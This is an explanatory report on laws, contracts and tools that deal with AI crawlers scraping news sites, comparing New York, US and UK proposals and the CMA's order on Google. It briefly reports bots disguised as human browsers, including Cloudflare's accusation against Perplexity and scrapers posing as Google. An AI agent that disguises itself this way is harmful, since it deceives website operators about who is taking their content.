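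Hochul does not appear to have signed or vetoed the bill. Such delays are normal in New York. NYPIRG's *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026) counted 388 of the year's 759 passed bills still awaiting her decision on 4 November. Clark reported in *Full list* (2026) that she decided 61 bills later that month and agreed to sign at least five of them in return for changes next year. She could make a similar deal here, perhaps to exempt archives. The act would take effect 90 days after becoming law, so if she signed it in mid-December, it would apply from mid-March 2027. Nobody seems to have challenged it in court.

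### From a log entry to a claim

Suppose the act is in force, and a weekly paper in Utica, New York, finds that one IP address requested 3,800 old articles between 2.10 and 2.50 one morning. The requests carried the user agent of Chrome on a Mac. Its website was slow throughout.

No reader opens 95 articles a minute, so the visitor was almost certainly a bot. The bot may really have been running on Chrome, in which case its operator could argue that the user agent was accurate. But it declared no purpose, so it was still a stealth crawler, and the website's slowdown is evidence that it was a burden. If the scraper had spread its requests over 3,800 home broadband addresses, the paper might have seen nothing unusual, and the case could have failed.

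The paper looks up the address and finds it belongs to a hosting company. It then asks the clerk of the state supreme court, which in New York is the main trial court, for a subpoena ordering the company to identify its customer and preserve any relevant records. Under the act, the clerk must sign within a reasonable time, and the paper doesn't have to submit evidence.

The hosting company could object in at least two ways. The act allows subpoenas against a "service provider", which it defines as a company that carries communications without changing them. A broadband provider clearly fits, but a hosting company could argue that it rents out computers rather than carrying communications. It could also point out that the subpoena is meant to come before a lawsuit, and that the act no longer lets publishers sue. The paper would then need to show another claim, such as copyright infringement.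 A hosting company outside the United States might ignore the subpoena.

If the subpoena works, the company might name Lantern Data, an imaginary scraping firm in Delaware. It might instead name a reseller, and the paper would have to start again with a business that may not count as a service provider. The customer may also have signed up under a false name, and the act requires a provider to hand over only the information it has.

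Once the paper has a name, it can take its evidence to the attorney general, who may decide not to pursue the case. If Lantern came back on 20 nights and a court counted one violation a night, the penalties could reach $300,000. The state would collect that money, and the paper would benefit only from the injunction. Under the April version, the paper itself could have sued Lantern for at least $10,000. If a court had counted every request as a violation, the claim for that one morning would have been $38 million.

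The paper could still sue for copyright infringement, but American law generally requires the owner to register an article first, and Lantern might argue that its copying was fair use. The New York act probably wouldn't cover an AI company that bought the articles from Lantern, because the act's definition of an operator includes a firm's owners and affiliates but not its customers.

### The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act in Congress

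The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), could apply to some of those customers. Under one of its two prohibitions, nobody may "deploy, direct, or cause to be deployed" a stealth bot in a way that is reasonably likely to burden a website's technical or commercial operation. An AI company that hired Lantern to scrape newspapers could be liable under that wording, but one that bought copies Lantern already had might not be.

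The bill also prohibits intentionally disguising a bot as a human user in connection with generative AI, whether or not the disguise harms anyone. This is close to what Cloudflare accused Perplexity of doing. The prohibition might also apply to an AI agent in a browser, like Comet's, though the agent's maker could argue that a human user sent the requests, so there was no disguise.

TollBit (2026) notes that the federal bill has the same main requirement as New York's but applies nationwide and to every type of website. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could seek penalties of up to $53,000 per violation. State attorneys general could also sue and claim damages for their residents. Publishers couldn't sue under the bill. The bill also gives the FTC no power to write detailed regulations, so the courts would have to decide how much traffic is a burden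 and what counts as a proper declaration.

Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July with Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, and Gus Bilirakis, another Republican. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The News/Media Alliance, a trade body for American publishers, wrote the bill, according to AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission*. A press release from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee (2026) quotes one of the bill's supporters, Robert Thomson, chief executive of News UK's parent company, News Corp, praising it for "unmasking these bad boy bots".

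Senators Roger Wicker and Ben Ray Luján introduced a Senate version on 18 November with the backing of 131 organisations, according to News/Media Alliance's *Over 130 News, Content, and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill* (2026). Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill. Pending bills lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. The bill would take effect 180 days after passing.

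### How the three proposals compare

The British column relies on public descriptions of Hinds's bill and its long title.

| | New York | Congress | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | News organisations with at least 1,000 monthly users in New York | Any website or online service | UK websites of any kind |
| Proof of harm | The bot's use must be harmful, but nobody need prove an actual injury | A likely burden is enough; no harm needed if an AI bot poses as a person | Apparently none |
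| Enforcer | State attorney general | FTC and state attorneys general | Not named |
| Finding an unknown operator | Publisher's subpoena to a service provider | Official investigation; no new power for publishers | A register of operators; no tracing power announced |

The harm test makes the biggest practical difference. A scraper that copies 50 articles a day from each of 1,000 newspapers without slowing any website would apparently break Hinds's rule simply by not registering. In New York, the attorney general would have to argue that lost licence fees are economic harm. The federal bill could apply either because the copying burdens the papers' commercial operation or because the scraper poses as a reader on an AI company's behalf. But the harm test would probably protect a student who runs a small, unregistered script.

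New York's bill is the most useful to a publisher trying to trace a bot's operator. Under the federal bill, the FTC would have to investigate, and it is unlikely to do that for every local paper that finds suspicious traffic in its logs. A register identifies only the operators who join it.

British publishers may already be able to identify an unknown bot operator through the courts. English courts can issue a Norwich Pharmacal order, which requires a company that has become innocently involved in someone else's wrongdoing to name the wrongdoer. A judge decides whether to grant one, and the publisher must show an arguable case that somebody has done wrong. Even without a subpoena clause, Hinds's bill could make that easier if it gave publishers a right they could enforce in court.

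### Objections from technology companies

NetChoice (2026), a trade association that opposes the New York bill, told legislative leaders in June that the bill's definition of a crawler was far too broad, citing search indexing, price comparison, security scanning, archiving and link-preview tools. Price comparison is a weak example because the bill covers only visits to news sites, but people often share news articles, so link previews are a better one.

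The definition is even broader than NetChoice suggests. It covers any software that "accesses a website" and doesn't require the software to be automated, so it literally includes a subscriber's ordinary browser. A court would probably reject that reading, and the harm test would protect people reading the news and most link previews anyway. But a company's lawyers would have to decide how much traffic is safe, with penalties of $15,000 a day if they were wrong.

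NetChoice also says it is unworkable to require operators to declare every possible use of copied articles. This objection seems right, because an operator knows what it plans to do with an article, but a truthful list of every possible use would be too long to be useful to the newspaper. The federal bill instead requires operators to disclose "any proposed use", which they can do. New York could fix the problem by adopting that wording.

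Another complaint is that operators could face penalties without knowing they had visited a covered news site. An operator whose bot crawls millions of websites can't easily tell which have a corrections process and 1,000 readers in New York. Operators could avoid the problem by identifying their bots on every site, and the bill's supporters presumably want them to do so.

NetChoice also says that the bill, like Hinds's, does not specify who is responsible when an AI agent acts for a customer, although the bill's definition of a crawler explicitly includes AI agents.

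### Objections from civil liberties groups

Civil liberties groups object to the disclosure rule itself. In *EFF Joins 18 Civil Rights Organizations Calling on Governor Hochul to Reject*, Alajaji and Noble (2026) published part of a joint letter asking for a veto. They work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which also supported Perplexity against Amazon. They point to The Markup, a news organisation that used bots posing as Firefox browsers to show that Amazon favoured its own brands in search results. ProPublica used software that imitated an Amazon customer and found that the site steered shoppers towards more expensive products.

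Those investigations show why some bots need a disguise, but New York's act would not have covered them, because Amazon is not a news organisation. They are more relevant to the federal bill, although it would probably still allow a reporter's bot that made a modest number of requests and had nothing to do with generative AI. The main risk is that a company under investigation might call the bot a burden on its "commercial operation" and ask officials to act.

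The letter's objection to subpoenas is stronger. A publisher could unmask a visitor without showing any misconduct or injury, and the act doesn't require the publisher to sue afterward. Suppose a newspaper executive wants to know who keeps opening old articles about the executive's own business dealings. The executive could allege that the visitor is a stealth crawler and ask for the name behind the address, even if the visitor is a rival reporter using an ordinary browser. The act doesn't require anyone to warn the reporter, although a broadband company might.

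EFF also argues that anonymity isn't the problem, because bots strain servers by making too many requests, which websites can limit by technical means. A bot can indeed overload a server while giving its real name. But limits on each IP address work poorly against scrapers that keep changing addresses, and they don't resolve publishers' complaint that AI companies take articles without paying.

The Internet Archive (2026), which preserves copies of web pages, says AI bots strain its servers too. But it wants the act vetoed, partly because news sites could use the disclosures to block archivists and researchers, and partly because the act would not help Wikipedia or libraries. The federal bill would cover their websites, but it would still require archivists' bots to identify themselves if they were likely to burden a site.

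The sponsors mostly answer by describing the harm to publishers. Gianaris's memo, quoted by Bloomberg Government, says stealth crawlers let technology companies "free ride" on journalists' work and draw readers away. David Donovan, who heads the state's broadcasters' association, said that many of the bots flooding news websites never identify themselves. These are reasons to require disclosure from AI companies, but they don't explain why a publisher should get a name without evidence. None of the sponsors seems to have publicly addressed that point.

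Having a judge, rather than a clerk, sign the subpoena would be a small change that could meet much of the objection. The judge could first ask for the log and some sign of harm, and give the person behind the address a chance to object. The Utica paper could easily pass that test with its 3,800 requests. The review would take some time, and hosting companies don't keep their records for ever, but the court could order the company to preserve them until the judge decided.

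### Constitutional limits and federal law

Hochul has rejected one AI disclosure bill on free speech grounds. On 20 November she vetoed a bill requiring generative AI systems to warn users that their answers may be inaccurate, Campbell reported in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). She objected that it would apply to artistic work as well as factual answers. The legislature had passed it almost unanimously, so strong support there won't necessarily prevent a veto of the crawler bill.

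The crawler bill is easier to defend on this point because it requires operators to disclose facts about their own software, which help a website decide whom to admit. American courts usually tolerate compelled factual disclosures by businesses more than other compelled speech. The subpoenas could be harder to defend, since courts often want some evidence before they unmask an anonymous speaker online. It is less certain that courts would protect someone who only reads or copies pages.

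Federal copyright law could also limit the New York act, because it overrides state laws that create much the same rights as copyright. A penalty for hiding a bot's identity and overloading a server is clearly different from a penalty for copying. But if the only harm were a lost licence fee, the operator could argue that New York was in effect punishing copying. This is one reason the attorney general might prefer to start with a case about a website that slowed down or crashed.

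An operator in another state could also object to the New York bill under the Constitution, which limits how far one state can burden business across the country. NetChoice warned that a "bespoke New York requirement" could undermine the existing national standard for user agents. The federal bill would not settle this, because it leaves other state and federal laws in place. If both bills passed, a bot visiting a New York newspaper's website would have to comply with both.

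## What publishers do without a new law

Without a disclosure law, publishers have to rely on contracts, detection software, blocking and licences. The newest idea is the search-only contract, a set of website terms under which search engines can index a site for free but companies that copy it for AI must pay. The Movement for an Open Web (MOW), which campaigns for more competition online, wrote the contract, and any website can use it for free.

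Ponsford reported in *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (2026) that 31 British websites had adopted the Search only Contract by its launch on 15 June. The PPA, a trade body that supports the contract, gives examples in its statement *Movement for Open Web (MOW) launches ‘Search only Contract’ over AI Harvesting*. They cover gadgets, cycling and football, and none is a national newspaper.

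### From website terms to a debt

A publisher links to the contract from its robots.txt file, its terms of use or the foot of its pages. Under the version on the trade news site Helicopter Investor, the *Search Only Terms Contract*, anyone who opens a page accepts the terms and owes £500 for each 24-hour period in which they visit. The publisher waives the fee for people reading for non-commercial purposes and for search engines that show short, unaltered extracts. A search engine that writes its own summary of an article loses the waiver.

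MOW expects a claim to go like this:

1. The publisher asks a chatbot what the site has written about some subject. If the answer uses the site's work, the publisher keeps it as evidence.
2. It sends the AI company an invoice.
3. If the company doesn't pay, the publisher sends a formal warning and allows at least 14 days for a reply.
4. It files a claim online for about £50, and a county court decides the case. Small claimants normally represent themselves.
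5. If the company loses and still doesn't pay, the publisher can send bailiffs to its British offices.

If the imaginary ExampleBot collected training material from the site every day, its operator would owe £10,000, the small-claims limit, after 20 days. To claim more, the publisher would have to use a procedure in which the loser usually pays the winner's lawyers, which is a serious risk for a small company suing Google.

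The contract's main advantage is that it avoids copyright law. An AI company can answer a copyright claim by arguing that nobody owns facts, but that argument is no defence to an unpaid bill. The publisher still has to prove that the company's bot visited its site, and the chatbot test is weak evidence because the chatbot may have drawn on a copy from a scraping firm or on another site that quoted the article. A server log entry showing GPTBot at one of OpenAI's published IP addresses is much better evidence, so the easiest companies to bill are the ones whose bots already identify themselves.

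### Candr Media's invoices

Candr Media, which owns Trusted Reviews, was among the first to adopt the contract. It runs two testing facilities and employs 25 full-time staff and about 100 part-timers and freelances, who may spend weeks on one review. According to chief executive Chris Dicker, OpenAI's bots hit the site 1.6 million times in one day, and ChatGPT sent it about 300 visitors that day (Ponsford, 2026, *Publishers versus bots*). The site went down several times, and Candr was told its hosting would cost more. Dicker said OpenAI didn't answer his emails or calls.

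It is unclear how much Candr could have charged for that day if the contract had been in force. Dicker speaks of £500 per article, while Helicopter Investor's version charges per visitor per day. A website can set a different amount in its own terms, so Candr's may differ. The possible bills are far apart:

| Way of counting | OpenAI's bill for one day |
|---|---|
| OpenAI as a single visitor | £500 |
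| OpenAI's three bots as separate visitors | £1,500 |
| £500 per article, if the bots opened 5,000 different articles | £2.5 million |

Adding the terms did not keep bots away from Trusted Reviews, which was still getting about 200,000 bot visits a day in June. Its new notice also replaced robots.txt rules that disallowed named bots, so a bot that follows robots.txt may now treat the site as open.

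On 18 June Dicker had not decided whether to send invoices. By 1 July he had decided to send them, according to James Rosewell, a co-founder of MOW, quoted in MediaCat's *Publishers take on gen-AI giants… with CCJs*. Rosewell expected court cases by September. Dicker had also created a program to automate the invoices and claims. Rosewell had put the contract on his own old blog and billed Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

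No payment or judgment seems to have become public by early December. Rosewell told MediaCat he was "not holding my breath for my 500 quid". He hopes enough small claims will push AI companies to negotiate licences with the publishers that use the contract. A company that ignores a claim can lose by default, so thousands of claims would at least be a nuisance. But if an AI company defended one case and won, other publishers might give up, even though a county court's decision doesn't bind other courts.

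Bailiffs may be less of a threat than they sound, because they can take only what the debtor owns. If an American parent company runs the bot and owes the debt, they cannot take office furniture that belongs to its British subsidiary.

### Whether a bot's operator can accept terms it never read

PPC Land's *UK publishers bill AI scrapers £500 per article using county courts* (2026) reports MOW's position that an AI company agrees to pay by visiting a site and then using its content in an AI service. No British court seems to have ruled on this.

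English law often holds people to terms they haven't read, provided they had reasonable notice. A driver who enters a car park past a clear sign accepts the charges on it. In 2015 the Supreme Court made a driver, Barry Beavis, pay £85 for overstaying at a retail park where the signs were large and numerous. Using a bot probably doesn't stop terms from binding its operator, because the operator chose to send it, even though the bot itself can't read a sign.

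The notice itself is weaker. A link at the foot of a page is easy to miss, and software that checks robots.txt for rules would normally skip a link to a legal document. Courts also expect clearer notice of harsher terms. In the 1980s the Court of Appeal refused to enforce a photo library's steep daily charge for late returns because the library hadn't drawn attention to it, and the customer paid a smaller sum. An operator could argue that a £500 charge for opening a page most people read for free is just as surprising.

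That defence is harder to use after the first invoice, because an AI company that has received the contract by post can't easily claim ignorance when its bot returns. An American court took a similar view in a case described in *Ticketmaster Corp. v. Tickets.com, Inc*, an article in a Berkeley law journal. Ticketmaster sued a rival for trespass, copyright infringement and breach of contract after the rival's bots copied the times and prices of its events. The judge rejected the first two claims but let the contract claim continue, because there was evidence the rival knew the terms. English courts don't have to follow that decision.

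The size of the fee is another problem. English courts won't enforce a charge for breaking a contract if it is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. Helicopter Investor's contract mostly presents the £500 as the price of access, which that rule doesn't cover. But Rosewell told MediaCat that the debt comes from using the content, not from accessing it. That makes the fee look more like a punishment for a breach, which would be easier to challenge.

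The terms are also so broad that a helicopter broker who reads Helicopter Investor at work is arguably a commercial user and could owe £500 for the day. Publishers presumably don't intend to bill their readers, but a judge might doubt that any visitor had agreed to such a term.

### Operators that nobody can bill

A publisher needs a name and address to send an invoice or file a claim. The newspaper has neither for the visitor it logged at 09:14:12, who looked like an ordinary reader on home broadband.

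Dicker can name many of the scraping firms that visit Trusted Reviews, including Bright Data and Exa, and says Candr may pursue them. Suing the AI companies that buy from these firms would be harder, because a contract normally binds only the people who made it, and a company that bought a scraped review may never have opened the website. The search-only contract defines a visitor as anyone who gains access "directly or indirectly", but that definition can't make an outsider a party to the contract.

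The contract reserves the publisher's right to seek the names of anonymous operators through a Norwich Pharmacal order, which would probably cost far more than £500. The contract also mentions website-blocking orders, which make broadband providers stop their customers from reaching a site that infringes copyright. Those could help against a pirate site that republishes articles, but a scraper doesn't need the public to visit it.

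The register in Hinds's bill would supply the missing name and address, but only for operators that joined it.

### The NLA's detection service

On 29 October 2026 NLA Media Access, which licenses publishers' content, launched a free service to help publishers find out who is scraping their websites. Brooker (2026), in *Free AI-scraping detection service to help publishers sign or sue*, explains that the service combines website data from participating publishers and looks for activity that may indicate scraping. It builds on the NLA's Text Tracker.

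Pooling logs helps because a scraper can look harmless on any one site. Suppose the same address opens 30 articles on each of 50 local newspapers' sites in a morning. To each paper, this could look like a keen reader, but someone who can see all 50 logs would find 1,500 articles opened from one address. A scraper that changes its address for every article would be harder to catch, unless its requests had something else in common.

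A suspicious pattern doesn't identify who is behind it. If the address belongs to a scraping firm, the NLA can approach the firm. If it belongs to a hosting company or a household, the NLA has the same problem as a single newspaper, though it may have better evidence to show a court.

Once the service has identified a company, publishers can seek a licence or take legal action with the NLA's support. The NLA is a licensing business, and its chief executive, Henry Jones, expects "significant" revenue in the long term but gave no figure. He argues that a scraper might get away with wronging one publisher but not 14,000 titles acting together. He cites Meta, which planned new terms that would have let it scrape publishers with Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp accounts, but delayed them after publishing bodies in several countries objected. However, Meta has a reputation to protect, so it is easier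 to embarrass than an unknown scraper.

### Blocking some bots and licensing others

Most large news sites already ask AI bots to stay away. In February 2024, Press Gazette found that 61 of 106 sites (58%) blocked at least one AI bot. Tobitt reported that by January 2026, 79% of the sites on Buzzstream's slightly different list blocked at least one training bot.

Policies varied widely among the 50 biggest sites. Of these, 34%, including the BBC, the Daily Mail and the Telegraph, blocked all 11 bots in the analysis. Another 14%, including the Independent and the Standard, let all 11 in.

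Some publishers are also blocking less than they think. Anthony Katsur, who heads IAB Tech Lab, which sets technical standards for online advertising, said his staff had found many typos and other mistakes in publishers' robots.txt files. If a newspaper wrote "GPT-Bot" instead of "GPTBot", for example, its rule would not apply to OpenAI's bot. Katsur wants all publishers to block AI bots together, even for only 72 hours, because he thinks nobody will pay for articles they can take for free. He acknowledged that publishers might face a competition lawsuit, but called that "a good problem to have".

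The French newspaper Le Monde licenses its content to OpenAI, Meta and Perplexity and tries to keep unlicensed scrapers out. Tobin (2026), in *How Le Monde is 'fiercely defending' journalism from bad bots*, reports that the deals have brought "significant" revenue, from payments and from new subscribers who arrive through AI products. She gives no amounts, so it is hard to say how much other papers could earn from similar deals.

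Le Monde uses Fastly's software to look for behaviour no human could produce. It blocks the bots it finds or sends them into a maze of decoy pages, which wastes the scraper's time and computing power. Paul Laleu, the paper's chief technology officer, says some scrapers first claim to be Google. If that fails, they try to get round the paywall, or buy a subscription and redistribute the articles.

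The blocking also protects the value of the licences, and News UK's allow list serves a similar purpose. But both papers have to pay for the defences, and a scraper that uses a paid subscription and loads pages slowly may still get through.

### What blocking does to a publisher's traffic

Blocking AI bots may also reduce a publisher's readership. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), Zhao and Berman, researchers at Rutgers and Wharton, found a 7% fall in visits. They studied 30 large news sites, including those of the Guardian and the Daily Mail. Of these, 24 eventually banned an AI bot, and the researchers used archived copies of robots.txt to find the week in which each first did so.

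They compared the change in visits at sites that had just blocked AI bots with the change at sites that had not blocked them yet or never did. If visits fell by 10% at the blocking sites and by 3% at the others, for instance, they would attribute about seven percentage points of the fall to the block. The comparison removes the effect of anything that affects all the sites equally, such as a quiet month for news.

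The researchers repeated the analysis with three sources of traffic data.

| Source of data | Estimated change in weekly visits within six weeks | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb, all visits | −7.1% | −13.2% to −0.7% |
| Semrush, all visits | −6.7% | −13.5% to +0.7% |
| Comscore, a panel of American households | −6.3% | −13.9% to +2.1% |

The Comscore panel matters most for publishers because it records only people's browsing. However, the range for the estimated fall in the panel includes zero, and a second statistical method put the fall at only about 2%. The evidence that blocking drives away human readers is therefore weaker than the evidence that it reduces recorded visits.

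Zhao and Berman also tested whether something else caused the fall. Before the blocks, traffic at the blocking sites had not been falling faster than at other sites, and when the researchers assigned the blocks to random dates, the effect disappeared. At 19 of the 24 sites, the new AI rules were the only change to robots.txt around the time of the block. That check would miss a new paywall or a redesign that didn't change the file.

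The researchers' preferred explanation is that AI products mentioned the papers that blocked bots less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. This is plausible for bots that fetch pages to answer questions. It is less plausible for training bots, because blocking one affects only models that a company trains later, and six weeks is a short time for such an effect to appear.

The effect may not last or apply to every publisher. After about 20 weeks the estimates were still negative, but too uncertain to distinguish from no change. The study also found no clear effect at sites outside the 50 largest. Its main analysis stops before May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews, and far more people use AI to find news now. A publisher deciding today can take the study as a warning that blocking can hurt it, but not as an estimate of how much. Zhao and Berman note that some publishers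 may accept a temporary loss to strengthen their position in licence negotiations.

### Archives and researchers

Blocking also affects people who have no part in the dispute. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, has copied billions of web pages a month since 2008 and gives the collection away. Academics often use it, and so do companies training AI models. Only nine of the 50 biggest news sites in Buzzstream's analysis allowed Common Crawl's bot.

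In April 2026, 20 publishers including CNN and NBC opted out of Common Crawl's web archive, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026). Their trade body, the News/Media Alliance, argued in *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content* that the archive was straying from its original purpose and enriching large AI companies. According to Tobitt's *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (2026), another American trade body, Digital Content Next, then sent a legal letter demanding that Common Crawl stop copying its members' protected articles and remove those it already had. Digital Content Next also questioned whether Common Crawl was honouring earlier opt-outs. The public list of opt-outs includes the Guardian, the Financial Times and the owners of the Sun and the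 Daily Mail.

Common Crawl's bot gives its real name, so publishers would learn little about it from a disclosure rule. They object to what other people do with Common Crawl's copies of their articles, which Common Crawl may not know when its bot visits. If Common Crawl deleted the articles, AI companies that had already downloaded them would still have them, but a historian starting work next year couldn't get them from Common Crawl.

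Publishers are also blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which lets anyone see how a web page looked in the past. The Conversation's *News sites are locking out the Internet Archive to stop AI crawling* (2026) explains that publishers say they support the archive's work, but fear that AI bots and people avoiding paywalls will use it to read their articles. They also hope to sell their back catalogues to AI companies, and a free copy lowers the price. More than 100 journalists signed a petition against the blocking, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*. Reporters want the archive because it can show that a politician's website has changed and can preserve their work after a newspaper closes.

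The search-only contract could also cause problems for archives. It bans systematic downloading except for search, so on a literal reading, a university library that saved a site's front page every day could owe £182,500 a year. A contract can't override the copyright exception for non-commercial text and data analysis, but a library that saves pages to preserve them may not qualify for that exception.

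Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, worries that the wider campaign against bots threatens the openness of the web, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Cloudflare blocks AI bots from scraping web content without permission*. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) cites estimates that about 25% of the thousand most popular websites restrict AI bots, compared with about 10% of the top million. Popular sites aren't always better, but if the best publishers restrict bots first, AI products that rely on the open web will have worse material.

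Research on blocking depends on open archives. Zhao and Berman could date each newspaper's block only because the HTTP Archive, which records how websites are built, had saved the old robots.txt files.

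## Google's bot and the British competition order

Googlebot already does most of what Hinds wants from a bot. It identifies itself accurately, and websites can check that a visit really comes from Google. But Google used the pages it collected for both search listings and AI answers, so a newspaper that blocked the bot to keep its pages out of AI answers also lost its visitors from search. In June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, ordered Google to let publishers refuse the AI uses of their pages and still appear in search results.

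### One bot for search and AI answers

When Google launched AI Overviews in 2024, it already had copies of publishers' articles for its search listings and didn't need to send another bot. To write an Overview, Google finds relevant pages in its search index and gives them to an AI model, which bases its answer on them (a step known as grounding). AI Mode, a version of Google Search that works like a chatbot, also uses grounding. A newspaper's log would show only Googlebot's usual visit, whichever product the article ends up in.

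Publishers could opt out of some of Google's AI uses by blocking Google-Extended in robots.txt, which told Google not to use their pages to train its Gemini models or to ground answers outside Search. But testimony in a US antitrust case revealed that Google could still use those pages in AI Overviews, Columbia Journalism Review reported. A publisher could keep its text out of Overviews by banning all extracts, but its ordinary search listings would then lose their previews.

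Staying in Google's results also hurt publishers. Columbia Journalism Review cites figures from Similarweb, a web traffic company, showing that the share of news searches that ended without a click rose from 56% to nearly 69% in the year after Overviews launched. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail and wanted the CMA to act, told the regulator that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89% (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*).

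### What the CMA ordered

The CMA used the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which lets it write rules for a single company that has "strategic market status", roughly meaning lasting power over an important digital market. It gave Google that status in general search in October 2025, proposed the rules in January and imposed them on 3 June. It didn't have to show that Google had broken any law. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* relies partly on a power to stop Google from "requiring or incentivising" publishers to use its AI services alongside its search engine.

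Publishers can now refuse Google in several ways, or will soon be able to:

| What the publisher refuses | How | Effect on ordinary search listings |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including search | Block Googlebot | The site largely disappears from Google |
| AI training, and grounding outside Search | Google-Extended | None, according to Google |
| AI Overviews and AI Mode, for a whole site | A switch in Google's tool for website owners | None, according to Google |
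| AI Overviews and AI Mode, for part of a site | Controls for whole sections, due by 3 December 2026, and for single pages, due by 3 March 2027 | The order forbids Google to lower the site's ranking |

The right to refuse training covers fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and the models behind AI Overviews. Google doesn't have to remove articles that its models have already been trained on. It can't get round a refusal by, for example, paying another firm to scrape the site, but it may use open-source datasets because these are available to everyone. Google could therefore still have an opted-out newspaper's articles from a public archive such as Common Crawl's.

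Google must also explain how it uses publishers' pages, credit them clearly in AI answers and link to them. It must tell each publisher how often its pages appear in those answers and how often people click on them. The CMA did not require separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, or a record of how often Googlebot visits and why, although publishers had asked for both.

The order protects publishers anywhere in the world, but only in answers that Google shows to people in the UK. Most of it took effect on 3 December 2026, and it runs until October 2030 unless the CMA changes or cancels it. Google must report on compliance every six months for the first year, and then annually if the CMA is satisfied. If Google breaks the rules, the Act allows a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or more than $35 billion for its parent company, Alphabet. Anyone who loses money because of a breach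 can also sue.

### Why Google kept a single bot

Many publishers, including the BBC and the Guardian, wanted Google to run separate bots for search and AI, as OpenAI does. A newspaper could then block the AI bot at its own server and see in its log how often each bot visited. Google called the separation an extreme remedy that would cause major disruption.

The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which gives the reasons for the order, concludes that separate bots would work about as well as better controls but cost more. It cites an estimate that Googlebot did about half of all web crawling in May 2025. A second bot on that scale would add little to any one publisher's costs, but the total across billions of websites would be large.

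Separate bots also wouldn't stop Google from passing articles from its search index to an AI model. With or without them, somebody has to check how Google uses the articles internally, and the CMA has the power to demand that information.

### Google's switch and the publishers' complaints

Google announced its switch on the day of the order. In *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, Google says that a site that opts out gets no visits from AI features, and promises that the choice won't affect the site's ranking elsewhere in Search. Google tested the switch with some British sites and made it available worldwide on 31 August.

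During the CMA's consultation, Google warned that the rules could restrict it more heavily than its AI rivals. It also objected to letting publishers refuse the use of their content for training while allowing it for grounding outside Search, because they could keep the traffic while withholding the material needed to build AI products. Publishers similarly complain that Google keeps their articles while sending them fewer readers.

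Publishers' first objection is that Google includes them unless they opt out. Stuart Forrest, who used to run audience development at Bauer Media, argued in Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* that an opt-in system would have forced Google to persuade publishers to take part. Will Hayter, who runs the CMA's digital markets work, said Google was free to choose either system. Google had little reason to choose opt-in, which would give it fewer articles.

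They also dislike having one switch for several features. Dicker, of Candr Media, worries that Google could eventually add all of Discover to it. Many publishers rely on Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles, for traffic. Paul Bannister of Raptive, an advertising company, compared the switch to "a light switch while keeping the power plant running". He wanted publishers to be able to stop both training and grounding. The order requires Google to allow this, but publishers have to use both Google-Extended and the switch.

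A more basic problem is that the AI answer doesn't disappear when a publisher opts out. Search Engine Land points out that Google would use another website. If the Telegraph withdrew its budget report, an Overview could draw on the BBC's instead, and the Telegraph's ordinary link might still appear underneath. Overviews would get noticeably worse only if many publishers withdrew.

A second order, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), might help newspapers. Imposed on 17 June, it makes Google rank results by objective criteria, including in its AI features. Owen Meredith of the Daily Mail thinks this means a newspaper's article should appear above the Overview when it is the most relevant result, according to Tobitt (2026), in *‘Travesty’ if publishers don’t take up chance to opt out*. If his reading of the order is right, newspapers would lose less by opting out.

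### Whether publishers have opted out

Few large publishers seem to have used the switch. Dicker said in the autumn that "everyone is holding off" because nobody wanted to give up traffic without knowing how much there was. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarises his comments and others reported by Digiday. The Economist had not tested the switch, and Carly Steven of the Daily Mail said it still mattered to be where users are. There is no public count of opted-out sites, but Google's reports to the CMA must include data on how many publishers use each control.

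One website opted out to measure the effect. Southern (2026) reports in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* that the site estimated AI features had been sending it 21% of its clicks, and saw a possible rise in clicks on its ordinary listings. If the 21% is a share of all its clicks from Google, the ordinary listings would need to bring in about 27% more clicks to make up the loss. A single site can't show what would happen to a national newspaper, but the result suggests that opting out can lose a site a substantial share of its clicks.

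Google began releasing the missing click data on 1 December, two days before the deadline. It went to publishers worldwide, according to Merca2's *Google abre a los editores de todo el mundo los datos* (2026). Google says half of the sites that appear daily in its AI features have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, did not see this on most of the sites he checked, though he warns that they aren't a fair sample. Even if Google's figure is right, it doesn't show how many people would have clicked on an ordinary result without an AI answer.

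Google has also begun adding a tag to links that people in the UK click in AI answers, so that publishers can see what those visitors do next. This could help test a claim by Liz Reid, Google's head of search, that Overviews mainly remove "bounce clicks", in which people leave a page almost at once. If she is right, the visitors who still come should stay longer than search visitors used to. The tag isn't wholly reliable. *Google's UK AI Click Tag Is Already Showing Up In Shared Links* (Southern, 2026) explains that it stays in the link when somebody shares it. If a reader copied a tagged link into a WhatsApp group, the newspaper could count everyone who opened it as a visitor from Google's AI.

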